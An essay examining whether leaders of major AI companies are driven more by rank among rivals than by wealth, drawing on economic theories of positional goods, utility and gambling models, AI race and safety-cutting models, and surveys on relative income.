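# Rank and status as motives of AI company leaders: whether standing among rivals matters more than wealth

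## What positional status means and how it differs from wealth and power

Positional status is a person's rank relative to others and the respect that rank earns them. Economists and sociologists have written about it since the end of the nineteenth century, mostly to explain why people keep competing for more when they already have enough to live well. The leaders of the main AI companies are an extreme case, because they have more money than they could spend and still compete hard to build the most capable AI first. They may want first place among a small group of rivals, which money does not buy outright. They may also have quite different motives that are hard to tell apart from this one from the outside.

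On 1 December 2026 the Forbes list put Elon Musk's fortune at $890 billion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had $244 billion and $225 billion, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had $218 billion. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, are newer to great wealth. They were worth about $20 billion each when the company went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion, enough to spend $100,000 a day for about 110 years even if the money earned nothing.

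Very large fortunes can rise or fall a great deal without changing what their owners can buy for themselves. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) put Musk's fortune at more than $1 trillion in early October. By December he had lost roughly $100 billion but was still first on the Forbes list, $513 billion ahead of Jeff Bezos. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in a month when Nvidia's shares fell 25%, and he dropped out of the top ten to fourteenth place, with $133 billion left. Huang could probably still buy anything for his own use in December that he could have bought in November, but his rank had changed. The list doesn't show whether he minded.

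Whether AI company leaders care more about rank than wealth matters because whoever controls transformative AI might be able to use it to seize power. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and the distribution of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument that very rich leaders have nothing to gain from seizing power assumes that they want wealth. Each further dollar adds less to well-being than the one before (economists call this diminishing marginal utility), so a person with $200 billion would hardly notice the step to $2 trillion. But leaders who want to be first might still have something to gain, however rich they are. Whether seizing power would bring them closer to the rank they want is an open question.

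### Comparison, and with whom

The idea that the rich want wealth for the sake of comparison goes back at least to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he argued that wealth confers honour and that its owners chiefly want to compare favourably with others. He rejected the conventional view that people accumulate goods in order to consume them, at least for those who accumulate most. He used the term "conspicuous consumption" for spending that proves a person's wealth, such as buying a house or giving a dinner because it is expensive. People need this proof, he wrote, because "esteem is awarded only on evidence".

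Veblen also explained why the process does not stop. A person who reaches a new level of wealth gets used to it and soon takes hardly more satisfaction in it than in the old one. The new level then becomes the starting point for the next comparison. People below the normal standard of their class are always discontented, and those who have reached it strain to widen the gap between themselves and the average, however wide it already is. Because each person wants to be ahead of everyone else, no general rise in wealth can satisfy them all.

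Veblen asserted this without measuring it. He was also describing a class that showed its wealth partly by not working, which fits company leaders poorly. His account can still apply to them, though. He thought people want to achieve things and dislike futile effort, and that under private ownership this becomes a drive to outdo others at making money. Among people who have all made money, the same drive could become one to build the best system. Veblen considered emulation the main motive, but he also listed comfort, security and the power that wealth brings.

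Half a century later the Harvard economist James Duesenberry built a theory of consumption on the same idea. According to the encyclopedia entry *Relative Income Hypothesis*, his relative income hypothesis holds that people's satisfaction from consumption depends on how it compares with a benchmark such as the average in their society, not on its absolute level. In the strictest version, only the ratio to the average counts. If everyone's consumption doubles, the ratios don't change and nobody is more satisfied. If one person's consumption doubles, that person gains and everyone else loses a little because the average rises. Standard theory assumed that each consumer's preferences were independent of everyone else's, and McCormick (2018), in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics*, describes Duesenberry's 1949 book as an explicit challenge to that assumption. In the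 1950s most economists moved on to theories without social comparison, such as Milton Friedman's.

In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the Cornell economist Robert Frank argued that the comparisons people feel are local. People measure themselves against a reference group of colleagues, neighbours and others whose success they can see. This group is a better yardstick than the national average for someone with $218 billion, who is so far above the average that no likely gain or loss could alter the comparison. People can also choose their reference group, which is the pond of the title. The same engineer could be near the top of a middling firm or near the bottom of an excellent one, and Frank argued that people will give up some pay for the higher local rank.

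On this view, the head of an AI company may care about ranking only against a handful of people, the heads of the other leading companies. Being richer than nearly everyone else in the world would be little comfort if one of those few had the better model. Frank's idea also suggests a way out, since someone who merely wanted to be first at something could choose a much easier field than frontier AI. Those who stay either care about this particular ranking or are there for some other reason.

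### Why growth cannot add first places

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the Austrian-born British economist Fred Hirsch explained why making more, which relieves scarcity for most goods, fails for some of the things people want most. He divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, output per worker can keep rising, so one generation's luxuries become ordinary in the next. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense, or that get worse as more people use them.

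Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never precisely defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the way he used it. Positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and if their quality is not to fall. Supply is limited for different reasons. Nobody can paint another Old Master, a status symbol loses its point when everyone has one, and an undiscovered resort is no longer undiscovered once the crowds arrive, though it may be just as beautiful. Hirsch put leadership in the same group as the resort because he thought people enjoy shared leadership less than leading alone.

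Hirsch thought that when too many people want a positional good, it gets crowded, its price rises until only the highest bidders are left, or people have to do more to qualify for it. He saw the last of these in competition for leading jobs. Candidates spend more years and money on qualifications while the number of jobs stays the same, so much of the extra effort is wasted.

First place is the extreme case of a positional good. A dictionary entry on the *positional economy* gives the example that not everyone can be president of the company, however much productivity rises. Similarly, if ten companies are racing to build a system and each doubles its money, chips and staff, there are still only ten places, and one leader can move up only if another moves down. If AI made an economy ten times as productive, there would be far more housing and medicine, but no more first places in any given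 contest.

The contest may still benefit everybody else. Donald Hirsch made a similar point about education in *Note Biografiche*, looking back on his father's book after twenty-five years. People use education to get ahead of one another, but a better-educated workforce may also make everyone more productive. A race between AI companies could likewise yield useful products, even though the companies are competing for a fixed number of places.

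Having more contests partly eases the scarcity of top positions. One company can lead in revenue while another leads on some test of capability, and the leaders of both can tell themselves they are winning. This works only as long as they care about different rankings. If several leaders want to be the first to build transformative AI, all but one of them will be disappointed, and that contest can't be repeated.

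Frank uses "positional good" in a somewhat different sense from Hirsch, to mean a good whose value to its holder depends relatively heavily on how it compares with what others have. Frank's sense is more useful for a question about motives. Both senses apply to the top places in any ranking, which are, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". Access to the seashore, which is scarce and in fixed supply, fits only Hirsch's sense, since people want it because they like the sea.

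Tyssedal concludes from this difference that people will compete wastefully for a good in fixed supply even if none of them cares about status. So a race among AI leaders is, by itself, weak evidence that they want rank. If only one company can end up in control of the most powerful systems, leaders who want that control will race for it, and so will leaders who only want to keep it away from someone reckless.

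Money can be positional in another way. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift apply the term to goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. Legal representation is one of their examples, since a good lawyer is worth less in court when the other side has a better one. Spending on AI chips is somewhat similar when companies are racing each other. A leader may therefore want another $50 billion to outspend a rival rather than to consume it. So having more money than they can use doesn't prove that AI leaders no longer want more, though it does suggest that they want it for some further purpose, which remains unclear.

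### Five motives that look alike

Coming first usually brings admiration and control, and people often treat the three as the same thing. In *Class, Status, Party*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished between power, class and status. He defined power as the chance to realise one's own will in a shared undertaking, even when other participants resist. Class depends on what people own or can sell in the market, and the chances in life that this gives them. Status rests on honour, the esteem (high or low) in which others hold a person or a group.

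Weber thought that property very regularly brings status in the long run, but that the two may well conflict at any given moment. The power that comes from money alone brings no honour. In older American clubs, he reported, the richest boss was expected to treat his own clerk as an equal over the evening's billiards. Honour can also lead to power. Some people want power without honour, and Weber's examples are the typical American party boss and the big speculator, who deliberately give up social honour.

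Weber used "status" mainly to describe groups that share a way of life and whose members dine together and marry one another. This report is about a few individuals, so it uses the word more narrowly, to mean the respect or deference a person receives from others, as distinct from money and control. Rank is a person's place in an ordering against named others, whether by wealth, achievement or fame, and a person can hold it without anyone respecting them or even knowing about it. Pre-eminence is being first in a field and being recognised by others as first, which is probably what most people mean when they say that a leader wants to win.

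At least five motives could keep a very rich leader in the race. The first is money for what it buys, which is the weakest candidate given the fortunes described above. The second is rank, usually together with the recognition that turns it into pre-eminence. The third is power, the ability to decide outcomes that affect others, whether or not they respect the person deciding. The fourth is autonomy, the freedom from having others decide for you. A leader who wants autonomy may have no wish to decide anything for others. Autonomy is still easy to mistake for power, because both give a founder reason to fight for control of the company. The fifth is the belief that their own company would do the most good with AI, or the least harm, and should therefore win the race. People can hold this belief sincerely, but it is also convenient for an ambitious person, who may be unable to say whether the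 belief or the ambition came first.

All five motives are reasons to race. They predict different behavior only when first place comes without some of the things that usually accompany it. The table shows how a hypothetical leader with only one of these motives would probably react to five such outcomes.

| Outcome | Money | Rank | Power | Autonomy | Belief in own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
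| A rival with the same values wins first | Minds only the lost profit | Minds a great deal | Minds, because the rival now decides | Minds only if the rival can give orders | Content |
| The leader succeeds, but in secret | Content if it pays | Unhappy, unless knowing it privately is enough | Content | Content | Content if the good still gets done |
| All the companies tie | Content if profits hold up | Unhappy, though less so than in second place | Half content, having to share decisions | Content, since nobody is on top | Content if the others are as careful |
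| The leader gets the title without control | Content if the title pays | Content | Unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy, unless those in control have the same aims |
| The leader gets control without credit | Content if control pays | Unhappy | Content | Content | Content |

The case in which a like-minded rival wins is the best test of what AI leaders say about themselves. Someone who races only because the wrong people might win should be pleased, and might even help the rival by sharing results or merging the two companies. Someone who wants rank has still lost, and losing to a close colleague could well be worse than losing to a stranger, since the colleague is in the reference group. But a leader who wants power would be just as sorry, so this case cannot separate rank from power. They can be separated by the cases of a title without power and control without credit, and Weber described real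 examples of both. His party boss had control without honour, and he wrote that in small subsistence communities the richest man was very often the chieftain, though this often gave him only honorific precedence.

It is less clear whether people can be satisfied by success that nobody else knows about. Veblen thought that visible evidence of wealth does almost as much for the owner's self-regard as for the opinion of others. If he was right, a secret triumph would fail to satisfy even the person who achieved it. But some people may compare themselves with rivals only privately, and they would be satisfied with coming first even if nobody else knew.

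A tie separates two forms of the wish for rank. Someone who wants to be first gains nothing from a tie, while someone who mainly fears being behind should find it acceptable, and might sign an agreement to keep all the companies level if they trusted the others to honor it. The two people could look the same for years, until they were offered such an agreement.

Real cases are rarely as clear as those in the table, because leaders have mixed motives. The first case hardly ever occurs in its pure form, since a leader who dislikes a rival can nearly always find some difference in values. Leaders' public statements are also of limited help. Wanting to do good is a much more respectable motive than wanting to beat a rival, so both kinds of leader have reason to claim it. Better evidence comes from choices in which a leader gave up one thing to get another, such as money for a title or credit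 for control.

### How strong a claim

"AI leaders care about status" can mean several things, and evidence for the mildest version does not carry over to the boldest.

The mildest claim is that AI company leaders would, other things being equal, rather be ahead of their rivals than behind. It would be surprising if this were false. Evidence about people in general supports it, unless there is some reason to think that founders of AI companies care less about rank than other people do.

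A stronger claim is that rank matters more to AI company leaders than further money. If another billion dollars adds almost nothing to a leader's well-being, even a faint wish to be first will outweigh it. Someone with $20 billion who gives up $1 billion to be known as the winner still has $19 billion and lives as before. The same proportion taken from a family with $50,000 is $2,500, which the family would feel. The size of a billionaire's financial sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of how badly they wanted what they got for it. Rank could matter more than further money even to a leader who cared about it far less than about power or a sense of mission.

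The strongest claim is that the wish for rank decides how leaders act in the race. If a leader lost that wish but kept every other motive and conviction, they would act differently, perhaps by releasing a model later or accepting a merger under somebody else's name. This is much harder to establish. A leader with no interest in rank might still race because investors, staff and competitors leave little room to do anything else. Another might care intensely about rank but act no differently because of it, since all their other motives favored the same choices. The evidence has to come from decisions leaders made when their motives conflicted. If a leader were offered real control of a winning project but someone else would get the credit, refusing for that reason would be strong evidence for the claim, and accepting would be evidence against it.

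## What follows in theory if a leader cares about rank

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. When the outcome depends on chance, they usually assume that people pick the option with the highest average utility. These formulas can show how someone who wanted to be first would behave differently from someone who wanted only money, and how strong the wish to be first would have to be to change a decision, but not what AI leaders actually want.

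### Whether a billionaire can have enough

Formulas with diminishing marginal utility can have very different implications for billionaires. One common formula sets utility equal to the natural logarithm of wealth. An extra dollar then adds one-millionth as much utility for someone with $50 billion as for someone with $50,000. But multiplying wealth by a given factor adds the same utility at any starting level, so going from $200 billion to $2 trillion adds as much as going from $20,000 to $200,000. Under this formula, utility keeps rising without limit as wealth grows.

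A steeper formula makes utility equal to minus one divided by wealth. Utility then rises towards zero as wealth grows but never reaches it, so there is a ceiling. Doubling a fortune always covers half the remaining distance to the ceiling. For someone with $50 billion that distance is a million times shorter than for someone with $50,000, so the doubling is worth a million times less. This person has had enough for all practical purposes. (The unit of utility is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to compare numbers from one formula with numbers from the other.)

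The argument that very rich leaders have nothing to gain requires something like the steeper formula. Diminishing marginal utility alone is not enough, because the logarithm has it too.

### A bonus for being first

Suppose a founder has $50 billion and a rival has $60 billion. The founder can bet $25 billion on a fair coin flip. Heads raises the founder's fortune to $75 billion and tails cuts it to $25 billion, so the average stays at $50 billion. If the founder's utility is the logarithm of wealth, winning raises it by 0.41 and losing lowers it by 0.69. The average change is about -0.14, so the founder refuses the bet.

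If the founder also gets a bonus, b, from being the richer of the two, winning the bet adds 0.41 plus b, because it takes the founder past the rival. Losing subtracts the same amount as before, because the founder was already second. The average change becomes -0.14 plus half of b, so the founder accepts the bet once b exceeds about 0.29.

That threshold is easier to judge in dollars. A founder with $50 billion would lose 0.29 in utility by giving up a quarter of it, so the founder takes the bet only if they would pay more than $12.5 billion for first place alone. That is a strong desire for rank, though perhaps not an absurd one in someone who would still have $37.5 billion.

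Winning a bet of $11 billion either way would also put the founder first, and a weaker wish to be first is enough to make the founder accept it. The bonus b only has to exceed 0.05, which is equivalent to about $2.4 billion. If the rival had $100 billion, neither bet could put the founder first, so no bonus would make either one attractive.

The same wish makes someone already ahead more cautious. If the founder had $70 billion and staked half of it against the same $60 billion rival, winning would not improve the founder's rank, but losing would mean falling from first place. The average change would be -0.14 minus half of b. For someone as far ahead as Musk was on the Forbes list in December 2026, hardly any ordinary bet could affect first place, so b would no longer matter to the calculation.

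With the steeper formula, the founder with $50 billion accepts the original bet for a far smaller bonus. The bonus needs to be worth only about one millionth of what doubling their wealth would be worth to the same person with $50,000. So even a very weak wish to be first can outweigh money for someone who already has enough of it.

### Status and gambling

Economists first brought status into the theory of risk to explain ordinary gambling. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage asked why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before at low wealth, more over a middle stretch, and less again at high wealth. People with such a curve insure against ruin but gamble for a large gain in wealth. Critics considered the middle stretch arbitrary.

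Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, supposed that people care about both their wealth and their rank in the distribution of wealth. They may then take a fair bet, even though each extra dollar is worth less to them in itself, because a win would move them past many more people than a loss would drop them below.

His working paper, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson, 1990), shows where this can happen. People want to gamble for rank only where there are more people just above them in wealth than just below. In a typical distribution with a single peak, that is true only below the peak, so the gamblers are in the lower half of the population. In a society with fewer people at each higher level of wealth, there may be nobody who wants to take a fair bet.

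Robson's result therefore doesn't carry over directly to billionaires. Someone who goes from $50 billion to $75 billion overtakes only a handful of people out of billions, so their rank in the whole population hardly changes. The founder in the example gambles because the bonus depends on beating one named rival. The conclusion depends on Frank's claim that people compare themselves with a small local group.

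Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, begin with two people who have the same tastes and two positions, one of high status and one of low status. They assume that status makes consumption more enjoyable, partly because it gives access to clubs and friends that others can't reach. When the two people have similar incomes, both prefer to enter a lottery in which the winner gets the higher status and more to spend. When one has a large enough lead in income, neither wants the lottery. This agrees with the example of the two founders, where the bets were attractive only while the rival was within reach.

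They also suggest why rich people seldom buy lottery tickets even if they like to gamble for status. Lotteries lose money on average, while start-ups and attempts to discover new products usually have a positive expected return, so people who can gamble on those do so instead. Founding an AI company would be a natural choice for such a person, but also for someone who just expected it to make money.

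If status depends on income rank, the gambling affects other people, because a winner pushes others down and a loser lets others move up. Gamblers don't take these effects into account. Becker and colleagues conclude that there may be more or less gambling than would be best for everyone together.

In the model Ray and Robson present in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (2012), such gambling never stops if investment has diminishing returns. Families pass wealth from one generation to the next, and diminishing returns mean that poorer families tend to catch up. If nobody gambled, everyone would end up with nearly the same amount to spend, and the temptation to gamble would become irresistible because a tiny increase would lift a person past many others. The gambling is also inefficient, meaning some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse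 off. When returns increase with the amount invested and people care only about status, families don't converge and there is an equilibrium without gambling.

By analogy, leaders who care about rank would take the most risk in an industry where followers keep catching up, because every lead is temporary and every place is within reach. They would take less risk where an early lead tends to grow. Neither prediction covers danger to outsiders. In these models the gambler risks money and harms others only by lowering their rank, whereas a shortcut in AI development might injure people outside the contest.

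### Behaving as if rank mattered

People can act as though they care about rank when they don't. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) try to explain why risky new technologies attract so much unprofitable investment. The investors in their model are rational and dislike risk, but they still overinvest in the new technology, sometimes so much that its expected return is negative. They overinvest more when the technology is riskier.

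Investors copy one another's holdings because they will later compete for things to consume. If a technology makes everyone else rich, those people can outbid an investor who stayed out. If it fails, an investor who joined in loses money, but so do the others. Each investor is therefore safer holding whatever the rest hold. In *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer get a similar result from people who care only about their own consumption but compete over future investment opportunities. In *Research*, an account of the work from Stanford's business school, DeMarzo says, "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich".

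The head of an AI company could be in the same position. If AI pays off, rivals with larger profits might outbid the company for the best researchers and chips, so matching their spending would make sense even for a leader who didn't care about rank. Heavy spending at poor expected returns therefore doesn't by itself show that a leader wants to be first.

Outsiders might be able to distinguish a fear of falling behind from a desire to be first by looking at the bets a person makes. Someone who fears falling behind should copy the rivals' bets, because then everyone rises or falls together. A person in second place who wants to be first has to make a different or bigger bet, since copying the front-runner exactly will keep them second. But a different bet doesn't prove that motive, because a company may simply think the others are wrong.

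### Contests in which losers also pay

In an all-pay contest, every contestant pays but only the winner gets the prize. A research race is an example, since the company that comes second can't recover what it spent on salaries and computing.

In the simplest version, whoever spends most wins, and the contestants all know that they value the prize equally. Nobody can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival who guessed it would win by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, where no contestant could do better by changing plans alone, each picks an amount at random. Competition raises average spending until nobody expects a gain, so expected total spending equals the value of the prize. For a prize of $100 billion, two contestants would spend $50 billion each on average, and five would spend $20 billion each.

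If winning is worth $50 billion to each contestant beyond the cash, expected total spending rises to $150 billion. The contestants as a group then lose an average of $50 billion in cash. They can lose this much without miscalculating, because each still breaks even on average once the value of coming first is included.

Leaders who compete for rank mostly spend other people's money. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a company and decides what it spends. Each dollar the company spends costs the founder ten cents, and a $100 billion prize brings the founder $10 billion. But the founder doesn't share the personal value of first place with the other shareholders. If first place is worth $5 billion to the founder personally, the company will compete as if first place were worth $50 billion. Investors could object, but they may not be able to tell whether the founder cares about rank or is merely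 optimistic about profits.

Sharing the money would not end the contest either. If two contestants agreed to split the $100 billion equally whoever won, they would still spend an average of $50 billion between them trying to be first. The total would be the same if the extra $50 billion were the value of controlling the technology instead of the value of rank.

Contests for rank become more expensive as a society gets richer. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* uses the mathematics of auctions to model consumers who care about how their consumption of one visible good ranks against other people's. In equilibrium, everybody spends too much on that good. When the society gets richer, almost everybody spends even more on it, and people at any given income are worse off than people with that income were before.

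In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model an all-pay contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is as intelligent as a human and can work on any kind of problem. Spending more raises a team's chance of building AGI first but never guarantees it, and possibly no team succeeds. They compare a team that wants the highest expected profit with one that wants the highest chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

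A team that wants to win can spend much more than one that wants profit. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the team has no active competitor, and the problem is so difficult that spending $25 billion gives an even chance of solving it. A team that wants profit stops at $25 billion and expects to make a profit of $25 billion. A team that wants to win spends $75 billion. The extra $50 billion raises its chance from 50% to 75%, which is worth only $25 billion in cash, so it expects to make no profit.

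A leader determined to win might also face fewer competitors, which Naudé and Dimitri consider safer. If the strongest team spends everything it can justify, a weaker team has no hope of covering its costs and stays out, but it may enter if the strongest team holds back for the sake of profit. Naudé and Dimitri don't say why a team would want to win beyond what it earns, so their determined team could want first place or control of AGI.

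### Cutting safety to win

In the models so far, contestants raise their chances of winning by spending more. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), they do so by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, mu, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.4 causes a disaster 60% of the time. Who wins depends mostly on capability when mu is large and on how much safety teams give up when mu is small.

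Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by mu. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, because the difference between the two only matters if there is no disaster. Against this, the team is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster whenever it wins, which costs it the same tiny amount divided by n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

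s × e / mu = 1 / n, and so s = mu / (e × n).

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions when the formula gives more than 1. With mu at 1 and five teams, safety is 0.2 at enmity 1, which means an 80% risk of disaster. The risk falls to 60% at enmity 0.5 and to zero at enmity 0.2. With two teams, the risk is 50% at enmity 1 and zero at enmity 0.5.

Knowledge makes matters worse. If every team can see every capability, the leading team needs only enough speed to discourage the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, for example, it chooses safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk, while a lead of 0.5 would let it be completely safe. The average risks for five teams, with mu at 1, are:

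| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to rank. Teams with little enmity are perfectly safe while they are ignorant, but not once they can see how close the others are. A leader who wants recognition has a reason to publish results that prove the company is ahead, and in this model rivals also learn from such results how much safety they would have to sacrifice to catch up.

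The more a team values being first, the higher its enmity. Suppose a team values safe AI at 1 whoever builds it, and values being the builder at an additional r. The model requires the team's own success to count as 1, and rescaling to match gives an enmity of r / (1 + r). If being first is worth a quarter as much as safe AI, enmity is 0.2. It reaches 0.5 only when being first is worth as much as the difference between safe AI and disaster.

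That second leader would be extraordinarily vain, because the disaster might kill them too. So a wish for rank probably isn't enough to produce the highest risks in the table. But the model assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Leaders who underestimate the danger could take the same shortcuts with a much weaker wish to win.

Enmity also combines several motives. A leader may dislike a rival's success because it means lost rank, profit or control, or because the rival has bad values and might do harm with the technology. In the model, teams behave the same whether lost rank or distrust accounts for 0.4 of an enmity of 0.5, so it can't be used to identify which motive is driving a race.

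The difference matters when someone tries to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The losers also value those causes at least somewhat, so they mind losing less and everyone takes more care. The promise has to bind all the companies because losers are comforted by the money the winner gives away. If one company's founders pledged to donate their own shares, they would not mind losing any less to a rival who had pledged nothing.

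Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided, which is true of profit but not of first place. Suppose five teams with no knowledge of capabilities have an enmity of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from lost profit and 0.2 from lost rank. Suppose also that each team would be as happy to see profits go to the good causes as to keep them. If all five promise to give all their profits away, enmity falls to 0.2 and the risk falls from 60% to zero. If lost rank accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5, the same promise lowers enmity only to 0.4, and the risk is still 50%. Distrust would be just as hard to remove with money, but inspections or shared control might reduce it, and it is hard to think of a comparable remedy for lost rank.

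### Agreeing to slow down

If racing is dangerous for everybody, the companies could agree to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the usual reason for thinking such agreements fail. They write mainly about countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Two competitors each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing each other.

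Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the expected dominance, so racing is in nobody's interest. Suppose they are right, and a competitor who races alone gets only 2 while the other still gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

A wish for rank can give them one. Suppose each leader adds their margin over the other to their own result. Holding back together is still worth 3, since the margin is zero. Racing alone is now worth 4, the original 2 plus a margin of 2. The agreement breaks down even though both leaders understand the danger and neither gains anything material by breaking it. With these numbers, it breaks down whenever a leader gives the margin more than half the weight of their own result. A leader who cared only about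 the margin would see no point in the agreement, because the margin is zero whether both hold back or both race.

This example gives the rival no chance to respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger stays the same or grows as that gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

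They find that the outcome depends on the level of danger. When danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, only pacing is, meaning that firms that start level at the safety limit advance no faster than safety research does. In between, either can happen, and firms may get stuck in a race although both would be better off pacing. In one of their examples, a leader who slows down for a while against a rival that never will ends up about 1.5% worse off than if they had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the leader racing.

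The firms in this model care only about profit, but its formulas can also be applied to leaders who value the gap between their own capability and the rival's as well. Valuing the gap increases the benefit they get from their own progress and the harm they suffer from the rival's by equal amounts. Suppose that safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 while the rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. Pacing then becomes possible at a danger level of 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. If concern for the gap raises the two rates to 3 and 2, pacing still becomes possible at 0.5, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 1.5.

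So a wish for rank of this kind wouldn't make it impossible for two firms to slow down together, since they would stay level, just as they would if they both raced. But it would keep a race going at levels of danger that would otherwise have persuaded one of them to slow down. A leader who prized even the smallest lead, like the founder in the earlier example who prized being first, might be harder to satisfy. These formulas don't cover that case, or the possibility that a leader might try to seize power instead of competing.

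Pacing is harder when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if rivals see each other's progress after a short enough delay. If leaders also care about the gap between themselves and their rivals, a secret lead is more tempting, so the delay would have to be shorter still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator follow their internal research.

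This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. But in their model teams choose once and can't react, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. If firms can respond, they can use the same knowledge to punish a rival who speeds up, and the prospect of that punishment can keep both slow.

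## Surveys on relative income and the wish for status

Researchers can roughly measure how strongly people want to be ahead of others. Some ask people what they would give up for a better relative position. Others check whether people are less happy when those around them earn more. Nearly everyone studied had an ordinary income, so the results apply to AI company leaders only if great wealth doesn't change how people feel about rank.

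### Giving up income to be ahead

*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,552 people in Germany, who were asked which of two worlds they would rather live in. Prices were the same in both. In the first, they would earn €3,000 a month after tax while others earned €2,000; in the second, they would earn €4,000 while others earned €6,000. About a third (32.8%) chose the first world, giving up a quarter of their income to earn more than others. The rest chose the higher income or had no preference.

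People choose the first world only if they care fairly strongly about relative income. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of their own income minus some fraction of the logarithm of everyone else's. The first world is then better only if the fraction is above 0.26. At that threshold, the person would give up about 0.26% of their own income to lower other people's by 1%. Someone with a fraction of 0.2 also cares about relative income but would choose the second world. The share choosing the first world may therefore understate how many people care about relative income at all.

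Some people might have chosen the first world for other reasons, so Behringer and colleagues also asked how much people compared themselves with others. Each extra point on a seven-point index of comparison was associated with a 3.7 percentage point higher chance of choosing that world. Accounting for attitudes to hard work and economic growth hardly changed the result.

People care about relative position more for some things than for others. Only 16.4% of the Germans chose to have more debt in order to have less than other people. But more people chose a child with an IQ of 100 where others averaged 90 than a child with an IQ of 110 where others averaged 120. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes two earlier American surveys. The first, from 1998, found that relative position mattered most for goods such as physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least for vacation time. The second, *Are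 Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), found that it mattered little for health and safety. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) found mostly similar results in France.

One explanation is that some outcomes are hard to judge without a comparison. A person can tell whether a vacation was long enough, but can't interpret an IQ of 110 without knowing what other people score. In *Less is more*, Bogaerts and Pandelaere (2013) found that people care more about relative position when they need such comparisons. The quality of an AI model is also hard to judge except against other models, so rank probably matters a lot in AI.

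### Being ahead and being seen to be ahead

In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (2025), Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues tried to separate the wish to be ahead from the wish to be seen to be ahead, using experiments with 4,934 Americans. In the income experiments, participants compared pairs of situations that differed in their own income, the average income in the country and what others believed their income to be. In the main version, they guessed which situation most participants would choose and earned an extra $2 if they guessed accurately. The researchers assumed that people would base their guesses on their own preferences, without the embarrassment of admitting to them.

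On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower average income by 1%. That is below the 0.26% needed to choose the first world in the German survey, so a typical participant would have rejected that world, as most of the Germans surveyed did. The answers also implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to make others think they earned 1% more.

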